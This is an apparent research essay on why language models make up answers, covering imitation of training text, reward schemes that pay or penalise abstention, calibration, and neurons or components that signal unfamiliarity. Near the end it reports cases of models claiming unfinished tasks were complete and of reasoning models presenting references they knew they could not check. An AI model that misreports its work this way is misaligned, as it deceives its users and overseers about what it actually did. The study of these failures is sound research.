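- With correct answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar training question, it abstained more and more instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers spread over familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, it abstained about equally often on both.

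The last version resembles the birthday example. Its training set contains many admissions of ignorance, but they don't match the gaps in what the model has learned, so the model learns how often to abstain but not when. In ordinary text, writers say "I don't know" based on what they know themselves, which is only a slightly better guide to when the model should abstain.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with rewards, where the model's fallback was to guess or to abstain, depending on which paid better.

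These experiments used small or mid-sized models and questions with short answers. The researchers also had to establish what the model knew, which took Gekhman and colleagues more than 15 million trial answers. Llama 3's developers did something similar in practice by matching their post-training examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Falsehoods that are already in the text

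A model can also say false things because people do. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) presents 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The paper tested several models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

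Errors on TruthfulQA also come from imitation, but there the model is repeating falsehoods from its training text, where they often appear many times. A better imitator reproduces them more faithfully. In the birthday example, the model can be wrong even if every sentence it trained on is true, because it makes up a date that nobody wrote. More text about the poet would help with her birthday, but more text that repeats a misconception would only reinforce it.

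Lin and colleagues suggested training models on objectives other than imitating text from the web. Training a model to say "I don't know" where it lacks a fact wouldn't be enough to stop it from repeating myths, because it has already learned the myth as an answer.

### Showing GPT-3 how to refuse

Two informal experiments from 2020 changed what GPT-3, then still a base model, was imitating without further training. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker used the prompt that OpenAI suggested for question answering, which contained five sensible questions, each with a full and confident answer. GPT-3 continued in the same style, stating that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

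Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then tried a different prompt, which described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions but says "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of that reply. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) tested this more thoroughly, using a longer prompt with more examples and always taking the most probable reply. GPT-3 now rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and answered 24 of 26 sensible ones. The nonsense question it failed to reject asked for the volume of a square, a mistake the author thought people on the internet probably make too.

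Nobody had rewarded GPT-3 for rejecting nonsense between the two experiments. Its weights were the same, and only the prompt had changed. The person answering in Lacker's prompt always has an answer, so the most plausible continuation is another answer, while the person answering in Cammarata's sometimes refuses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense* says that OpenAI's standard prompt later used "Unknown" in the same way.

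GPT-3 learned to recognise nonsense only superficially from these examples. It replied "yo be real" when asked how a computer hard drive works, apparently because both "How" questions in the prompt were nonsense. Adding two ordinary "How" questions fixed this. It also refused to explain why Hawaii has so many rainbows, because one of the nonsense examples was about both. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that such prompts lead GPT-3 to separate usual questions from unusual ones, and the refusal about rainbows fits that.

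Rejecting nonsense is also different from admitting ignorance. GPT-3 refused to give Google co-founder Larry Page's password, but it predicted that the New York Yankees would win the World Series in 2055. By the author's count, it refused to answer five of the ten sensible but unanswerable questions.

### Why made-up answers sound sure

Binary grading rewards a model for answering, but not for sounding certain. "15 June" and "I'm only guessing, but perhaps 15 June" earn the same mark if the grader looks only at the date. The certain tone comes from imitating writers who know more than the model does. Most people who state a birthday in writing have checked it, so they don't hedge, and a model that imitates them doesn't either. GPT-3's sentence about Queen Elizabeth has exactly the same form as the true sentence about Eisenhower in Lacker's prompt.

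I don't see how a reward could explain this tone in a base model, since nobody has rewarded its answers. The cause is less clear in assistants, because developers often train them on people's preferences between answers. The Decoder quotes Schulman as saying that this rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Preference training may therefore strengthen a tone that the model first learned from text.

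Through the same mechanism, a model that has learned only how often people say "I don't know" will sometimes say it about a fact it could have given, as Kang and colleagues' third trivia model did. Trying to score well would not explain these abstentions, because they lose points the model could have earned.

### Is imitation itself a kind of reward?

One could object that log loss is also a score. Training adjusts the model to do well on it, and a model that gave "I don't know" a high probability in the birthday example would score badly. On this view, the text-modelling explanation is just the incentive explanation with a different scoring rule.

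The incentive explanation requires a score that ranks a wrong answer at least as high as an abstention. Next-token prediction also optimises a score, log loss, but it only measures how well the model predicts what someone else wrote. Predicting "I don't know" scores well where the writer wrote it and badly where the writer gave a date, whether or not the model knows the date.

The two explanations therefore imply different changes. Kang and colleagues got their model to abstain by changing the text it imitated, without penalizing wrong answers. Penalizing wrong answers on every leaderboard would not change the log loss on an obituary.

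## What happens when the training reward is changed

New leaderboards would not change pretraining, but they could change post-training, where developers often reward a model for its own answers. Several research groups have each trained copies of a pretrained model under different rewards and compared how often the copies make up answers. Because the copies share the same pretraining, differences between them come from the later training.

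### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes an early comparison of the model before and after post-training. On a multiple-choice exam, the base model's probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. After post-training, the average difference was 7.4 points. Post-training had several stages, and we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the increase.

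*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the base model, one trained on demonstrations, and one trained further on preferences between pairs of answers. The first two are better calibrated than the third, which is significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and training on demonstrations both use log loss, a proper scoring rule, and preference training does not. The result covers only one family of models, but it fits the example of the poet's birthday, where log loss and a reward for right answers favoured different probabilities.

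A badly calibrated model doesn't necessarily fabricate more. For example, a model that always gives its most probable date will get more answers right than one that samples from the possible dates. To find out how a reward affects fabrication, researchers have to count abstentions as well as measure calibration.

### Rewarding only right answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned 1 point, and everything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. They then tested the models on word problems that have no solution. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of these before training and 8% after. The other three models refused 1% or fewer after training. Refusals also fell on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens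 are located.

All the training problems had solutions, so refusing had never earned a point. Shi and colleagues therefore replaced 10% of them with unsolvable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. For example, they deleted a number the solution needs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now refused 85% of the unsolvable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy on ordinary school problems was 85%, compared with 90% without the unsolvable examples. The smallest of the four models hardly improved until 30% of its training problems were unsolvable.

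This reward teaches a model to recognise impossible questions rather than to admit that it doesn't know an answer. "I don't know" still earned nothing on a solvable problem, so an unsure model did best to refuse only when the problem was more likely to be unsolvable than its answer was to be right. Kalai's birthday has a correct answer, so a model that followed this reward would still guess.

Training on maths can also affect behaviour that has little to do with maths. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) discusses an experiment by Yin and colleagues on "tool hallucination", in which a model calls a tool it doesn't have, such as a search engine. Rewarding a model for right answers to school maths problems made this more common, although the training involved no tools. But Yin and colleagues saw the same effect when they prompted a model to reason before answering, without any new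 training, so the reward may be only part of the cause.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards directly. They trained copies of the same models on the same questions, giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under the two-valued reward, "I don't know" also earned −1, which is binary grading on a different scale. Under the three-valued reward, it earned 0. Another copy learned to imitate the correct answers without any reward. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions, with no documents to consult:

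| Further training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence so far for the incentive explanation. Changing the value of an abstention from −1 to 0 cut wrong answers by two thirds. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with 70.6% wrong under the two-valued reward and 12.9% under the three-valued one.

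Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. The training method compares each reward with the group's average and makes above-average responses more likely. Under the two-valued reward, the average is −0.75, so the abstentions and wrong answers are both below average and become less likely. Under the three-valued reward, the average is −0.375, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If all the answers are wrong, the two-valued reward is −1 for every response and the model learns nothing from the group. The two-valued reward can therefore make abstaining less likely, but never more likely.

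The copy trained by imitation made the most errors in the table, and it stopped abstaining even though no one rewarded it for guessing. Its training examples always contained an answer, so it learned to always give one. The text-modelling explanation predicts this result, which also agrees with what Gekhman and colleagues found when they trained a model on facts it didn't know.

The two-valued reward doesn't always increase fabrication, either. When Llama could consult documents, the reward reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, even though the model almost stopped abstaining. The model got better at finding the answer, which outweighed the extra guesses.

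Wei and colleagues also varied the payment for abstaining. On CRAG, the set of questions they used for training, and with documents available, the results were:

| Points for "I don't know" | Should answer if at least this sure | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

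The model abstained more when the reward for abstaining was higher, as the incentive explanation predicts. But it didn't follow the thresholds closely. In the last row, about 76% of the answers it gave were right. If it had answered only when it was at least 75% likely to be right, its accuracy on the questions it answered should have been well above 75%, because it must have been almost certain of some answers.

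Abstention learned from rewards also seems to carry over to new subjects better than abstention learned by imitation. Wei and colleagues trained another copy to imitate "I don't know" on every question that it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. On school maths problems, which were not part of the training, this copy abstained 91% of the time and solved 2%. The copy trained with the three-valued reward solved 85%, slightly more than the original model.

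### A reward under which abstaining is always safe

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward that favours abstention even more strongly. Another model compares each response with documents from the web. The response earns 1 point if it doesn't contradict them and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the point.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on requests from real chatbot users, then tested it on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. When they made the model give its best guess, its accuracy was almost unchanged, at 20.6% on PopQA compared with 20.2% before training. The model knew about as much about these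 subjects as before, but it now withheld many of its wrong answers.

The result was similar in longer texts. The average number of factual claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 before training to 13.6 afterwards. Nearly all of this drop was in false claims, since the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

A model that maximised this reward would never answer a question, because an abstention always earns one point and a guess earns one at most, whereas binary grading favours always guessing. The model kept answering because training also penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses such a penalty, called KL regularisation. When Chen and colleagues weakened it, the model began to give short, uninformative replies. They also stopped training if performance on any of their general tests fell by more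 than 10%. The good results therefore depended on the model never fully maximising the reward.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model answer every question and also state how sure it was. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The model earns 0.09 points on average if it states 30% confidence, and −0.4 if it states 100%. In general, an honest model with a probability p of being right earns p² on average. It therefore does best to give its most likely answer and state its real confidence.

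Not every proper scoring rule works here. If log loss replaced the squared term, the honest answer would earn −0.31 on average. The model could score higher by giving an answer it knew to be false and stating 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

The reward was tested on Qwen2.5-7B with HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the necessary paragraphs had been removed, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

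| Further training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model does badly because this test uses the confidence it states in words, which can be far off even if its probabilities for different answers are well calibrated. Training with the right-or-wrong reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.37, probably only because the model got more answers right. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain would have exactly that error. Its 0.46 on the other tests is also the error it would have if it always claimed to be certain, given its accuracy there.

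The confidence reward doesn't remove false answers. On HotpotQA, both trained models were wrong on more than a third of the questions. But a wrong date marked "20% sure" is no longer a fabrication. On subjects outside the training, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so users could not fully rely on it.

### When a penalty silences the model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study training that penalises errors and lets the model abstain. A model that followed the scoring rule perfectly would answer only the questions it was sure enough about. They show that training can instead produce a model that answers nothing, and that abstention can remove both the reward gradient and the pull towards the original model.

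Suppose wrong answers lose 4.5 points, so the model should answer only if it is at least 82% sure. Half of the training questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 20% right. On average, an answer then earns about 0.73 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one.

| What the model answers | Average score per question |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | −1.34 |
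| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the easy questions | 0.36 |

At first the model answers nearly everything, so training mostly teaches it that answering loses points. If it can't yet tell easy questions from hard ones well, it starts to answer fewer of both. Its average score rises from −1.34 towards 0, so a developer watching the score would see steady improvement.

The model could still reach the last row by learning to answer the easy questions again. To see why it may not, let a be the probability that it answers, controlled by an internal score v. Training adjusts v in proportion to

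a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the average number of points that answering earns, v₀ is the original value of v, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The term with β pulls v back towards v₀. But the factor a(1 − a) multiplies both this term and the reward term. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time, so both terms shrink as the model answers less often. A model that almost never answers gets almost no evidence that answering the easy questions would raise its score.

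The KL penalty, which pulls the model towards the original, is also weak. If the original model answered 88% of questions, never answering adds about 2.1 to the KL divergence. With β at 0.01, a typical value, this lowers the reward by only 0.02 points, compared with the 1.34 points that the model gains by no longer answering everything.

Che and colleagues prove that this collapse does not occur if each question has its own v. The easy questions then keep their positive score, and the model continues to answer them. The collapse occurs because the questions share parameters, so losses on the hard ones also make the model less likely to answer the easy ones.

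They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions it could reliably answer correctly. In each of three runs, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to reply, it still got 94–97% of these questions right, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering almost entirely just as quickly, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered.

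Che and colleagues designed these experiments to cause a collapse. They chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, and they made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They did not test models that refuse in their own words, and both models they tested belong to the same family. Wei and colleagues' models didn't collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that the questions used to train those models may have been easier on average, or included helpful documents, so that answering everything did not lose points.

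Training can also remove the effect of a penalty's size. Many developers use a method that divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group of responses. Suppose seven out of eight responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer then counts as about −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. A right answer in its place would count as about +2.65. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, although a 9-point penalty should make it abstain unless its answer is at least 90% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues used a 1-point penalty, for which this makes no difference.

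Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, much as Damani and colleagues' model does. Once the model is in use, the developer withholds its less confident answers. In their tests with the smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%.

These results limit what we can conclude from incentives alone. A scoring rule determines which behaviour would score best, but a trained model may not learn that behaviour. A leaderboard that penalises errors might produce models that abstain too much or ignore the size of the penalty.

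### Rewards for answers that people like

Most chatbots also learn from preferences, which are harder to analyse than right-or-wrong grades because people like answers for many reasons. Chen and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which another language model rated the overall quality of each response from 0 to 10. Under this reward, the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's longer texts rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1. This kind of reward is higher for detailed answers but barely depends on whether the details are true.

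Preference training can also reduce fabrication. Chen and colleagues made pairs of responses in which the more accurate one was preferred, and trained another copy of the model on them. Its share of false claims fell to 53.4%. The effect depends on which answers raters prefer, and raters can't easily prefer the accurate one if they don't know the facts.

### Fabrication in reasoning models and current rates

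Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often train on maths and programming problems with right-or-wrong rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for two such models, o3 and o4-mini, reported hallucination rates of 33% and 48% on PersonQA, a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the older reasoning model o1. o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, and OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall. These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the increase.

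Ravikumar reports that Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average across 20 datasets, though this figure comes from only two pairs of models. Reasoning also doesn't have to increase fabrication, since GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

Current models still often make up answers to difficult factual questions. Judging by the scores from Kalai and colleagues' February 2026 test, models answered from about 28% (Gemini 3 Pro) to about 47% (Grok 4) of SimpleQA questions wrongly. SimpleQA questions are hard for models, and these models could not search the web, so the rates in everyday use are probably much lower.

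AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each error. Ravikumar notes that only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored above zero. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten, counting only the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its accuracy was 57%, so out of every hundred questions it got about 38 wrong and declined about 5, for a score of about 19. It did well by the previous year's standards because it knew more, but it still guessed most of the time when it didn't know. If it had abstained on every question it got wrong, it would have scored 57.

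### Do rewards create the false answers?

The experiments establish that rewards change how often a model abstains, but the evidence suggests that rewards mostly don't create the false statements it makes when it answers. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the two-valued reward eliminated abstentions, which had made up 14.8% of Llama's responses. Right answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and wrong ones by 10.2, which is roughly what we would expect if the model had started to give its best guesses where it had previously abstained. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reward for avoiding contradictions changed how often the model gave its best guesses but hardly changed the guesses themselves.

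The quality judge comes closest to an exception. It may have led the model to invent details that it would otherwise have left out, but when a model adds a date or a job title to a biography, it still draws on what it learned from text. The log-loss version of Damani and colleagues' reward would be a clearer exception, since it favours answers that the model can identify as false, but they ruled it out on theoretical grounds.

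Rewarding abstention also leaves many errors in place. After Chen and colleagues' training, Qwen3-8B still got more than a quarter of the PopQA questions wrong, although "I don't know" would have earned a guaranteed point each time. The training penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which may explain some of these errors. Others may be errors that the model can't distinguish from its correct answers, and rewarding "I don't know" does little to prevent those.

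## Whether a model can tell that it is guessing

Whether a model can tell its made-up answers from learned ones also affects what we should call its behaviour. A model that represents its own ignorance and answers anyway resembles a student bluffing in an exam. If the model represents an invented date in the same way as a stored one, its behaviour is more like that of a patient who fills a gap in his memory without noticing.

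These descriptions predict different things about the network. If a model is bluffing about Kalai's birthday, researchers should find an internal signal that it doesn't know the date before it answers, and strengthening that signal should make it decline. If it is confabulating, its internal state should look much as it does when it recalls a birthday correctly. The signal may also exist but have no effect on whether the model answers, which would fit the indifference to truth that Hicks, Humphries and Slater mean when they call ChatGPT's output bullshit.

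### Asking a model whether it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried two methods on Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. In the first, the model answered a question, then judged whether its own answer was true or false. When the largest model was given a few examples of the format, the answers it rated as probably true were right far more often than its answers in general. It did even better if it saw several of its own attempts before judging one of them. Without examples, it rated most answers as about 50% likely to be true.

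In the second method, they trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The model first answered each trivia question 30 times, and its share of right answers was the target. Such predictions are often scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher prediction than one it usually can't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. After training on trivia, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test of completing stories. Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming to the training raised the LAMBADA score to 0.85.

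A model that predicts its own success may partly have learned which questions are hard for everyone, which isn't self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability that were pretrained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so at least part of the prediction seems to be about the model itself. However, training them to make these predictions adjusted the whole network, so the result doesn't show that a model could predict its own success before it was trained to.

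When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option on a multiple-choice exam with "none of the above", the largest of these base models chose it too rarely, and giving it 20 examples didn't help. This suggests that a bias towards giving a definite answer can exist before anyone has graded the model's answers, although "none of the above" is not the same as "I don't know".

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

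Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied the internal states of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. One component responds to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

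Ferrando and colleagues found these components in the base model, but the components also affect the chat model. The researchers asked the smallest chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model decline to answer almost every time, while removing that component's influence made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

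The effects were weaker in two larger models. The added signal was also about twice the size of the model's entire internal state at that point, so the experiment may show more about what the component can do than about what it normally does. The result still suggests that post-training reused a mechanism from pretraining. A base model can apparently detect that a name is unfamiliar before it has learned to decline to answer.

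Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot from Anthropic, has a similar mechanism. When researchers gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it replied that it could find no record of him. Components that make the model decline to answer seem to be active by default in any chat, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan's suppresses them. When researchers artificially activated the components for known names in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

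This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known" components, which held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these components strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

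The Karpathy answer looks more like confabulation than bluffing, because the internal signal wrongly indicated that the model had an answer. But this is a single case, and the researchers got clear effects only by changing the components a great deal. Activating the "unfamiliar name" components was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

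### False answers that look like memories

A model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. It may also write that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland without having learned anything about her. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that these errors come from different processes, and that only the second kind leaves a clear internal trace.

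To find which false answers were associated with the person's name, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classed a false answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. About 16% of the false answers from Llama 3 8B were of this kind.

They then tested how well various methods could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. They also trained two copies of the model to decline, one on each kind of error, while keeping its correct answers.

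| Llama 3 8B | Errors associated with the name | Other errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best detector using internal states (AUROC) | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Detector using the answer's probability (AUROC) | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Declined after training on that kind of error | 33% | 82% |

The copy that learned to decline in 82% of cases like Brenda Johnston's declined in only 28% of cases like Obama's. It also declined 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, so it was no better than chance at separating the Obama errors from correct answers.

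The mix of errors depends heavily on how famous the subject is. For the least-known subjects, 94% of all answers were errors like Brenda Johnston's and 1% were errors like Obama's. For the best-known subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%. A model could therefore probably learn to recognise when it is making up a little-known poet's birthday, but it may not be able to learn to recognise a false claim about a president.

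Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored information about the subject, not whether its answer is true. Part of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from how they defined the groups, though they found the same pattern when they changed the network in other places. They tested only two fairly small models, on short factual completions.

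### Neurons linked to fabrication

Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) searched six models for individual neurons, the basic computing units of a network, that predict made-up answers. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the false answers from the true ones using as few neurons as possible.

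A classifier could often detect made-up answers using fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons. For Gemma 3 27B, it correctly classified 83.6% of answers to new trivia questions, compared with 65.2% for a classifier that used randomly chosen neurons. It reached 95.9% on questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The method failed on these questions for Llama 3.1 8B, where the selected neurons scored 43.1% and random ones 50.6%.

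Amplifying the selected neurons generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, repeat misleading claims from the prompt, give up correct answers when challenged, and follow harmful instructions. In one example, a model invented details about cats' feathers. Gao and colleagues therefore think the neurons carry a general tendency to comply with the user, and that fabrication is one result. On this reading, the neurons indicate pressure to answer more than ignorance.

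Gao and colleagues trace these neurons to pretraining because the classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, and because post-training changed the neurons less than average in most of the models. This supports the text-modelling explanation, but it fits poorly with the word "compliance", since a base model has no user to please. Perhaps the neurons first helped the model continue a text in the expected form, and post-training turned this into giving users what they ask for.

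Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and could again detect false answers. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on a set of general questions from the web.

A different choice of neurons would probably have worked about as well. Of the 22 neurons that the method selected in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it did not select, and none of the 22 was selected for all three sets of questions.

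Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, only about one percentage point lower than the 48.2% that resulted from switching off random neurons in the same layers. Cavus and colleagues consider this a causal effect, and it is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the model fabricated less, because their grader counted refusals as wrong answers. A drop in accuracy could mean more refusals, more false answers or both.

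### Does the model use the signal?

Researchers may be able to read uncertainty from a network even if it plays no part in what the model does. A classifier's success at detecting uncertainty therefore can't establish that a model is bluffing. We also need evidence that the uncertainty affects whether the model answers.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this question in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded how much probability each model gave to its chosen answer. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option to abstain and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly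 as the question's difficulty or wording did.

They also changed the internal state of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its state on questions where it strongly favored answering over abstaining and its state on questions where it favored answering only weakly. Adding or subtracting this difference moved its abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. When it abstained least, 53.7% of its answers were right, compared with 59.2% when it abstained most.

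Something in Gemma's internal state controls whether it abstains, but it may not be only confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues selected the questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so the difference could include a simple preference for option 5, the option to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the real answers, but this is hard to distinguish from abstaining less because Gemma always chose the most probable option.

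GPT-4o also made poor use of its confidence. Its first-round probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. But assuming it would otherwise have repeated its first-round answers, it withheld about 63% of the wrong ones and 53% of the right ones. A model that abstained whenever its confidence was low would have withheld far fewer right answers.

Whether a model acts on its confidence also depends on the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording they used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, but it responded much more strongly to some paraphrases of the same instruction. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions even with the earlier warning, and the researchers left it out of their analysis.

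A model's answers can also fail to reflect a difference that it represents internally. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component for familiar names made "Yes" less likely, but such changes had modest effects.

Their experiments came closest to showing a bluff in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model. They considered only questions that it had answered rather than declined. One component tended to be more active just before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this component responds to passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The model's state therefore contained a sign of uncertainty before many of its wrong answers, and it answered anyway. The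 sign is far from reliable, though, and even if it helps predict errors, the model may not have been able to use it to avoid them.

### Written reasoning and later admissions

Reasoning models sometimes leave more explicit evidence. OpenAI has reported cases, starting with its model o1, in which a model's written reasoning shows it making up a reference and acknowledging that it can't check it. Presenting such a reference to the user as real looks much more like bluffing than confabulation.

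A model's written reasoning is also generated text, and it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a target answer to a calculation and worked backwards, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Its written steps looked as if it had worked forwards.

Once a model has written that it can't check a reference, that information is available to it, whatever caused it to write the words, because they are part of the text from which it generates its reply. We can conclude much less when a model makes no such admission, because it may have an internal sign of uncertainty that it never puts into words.

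In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports a related pattern in longer tasks. He worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.5 in particular often stopped before finishing a large task and claimed to have completed it. When he asked whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically replied immediately that it had not.

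Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. He thinks they try to appear successful through a mix of habits that did well in training, motivated reasoning and confabulation. He doesn't think they have a coherent goal of deceiving anyone. He mainly blames training that gives rewards for work that is hard to check, which extends the incentive explanation from factual questions to whole projects. His account rests largely on his own experience with unusually difficult tasks, where he expects such behaviour to be more common.

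Models' admissions that they left work unfinished are weaker evidence of bluffing than they may seem. A record of the work is usually still in the model's context, so when someone asks, the model can compare that record with its instructions, even if it had not done so before. Greenblatt himself is unsure whether the model could readily have known earlier that the work was unfinished. When asked for Kalai's birthday, a model has no such record to check.

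### Bluffing, indifference or inability

GPT-4o abstains more often when its answer is less likely to be right, which counts against a strong version of the bullshit thesis, in which a model's behaviour is entirely indifferent to truth. Supporters of the thesis could reply that a model can respond to a sign of error without caring about truth, just as a smoke detector responds to smoke without caring about fires. That seems fair, but it turns the thesis into a claim about what machines can care about, which experiments on abstention can't settle.

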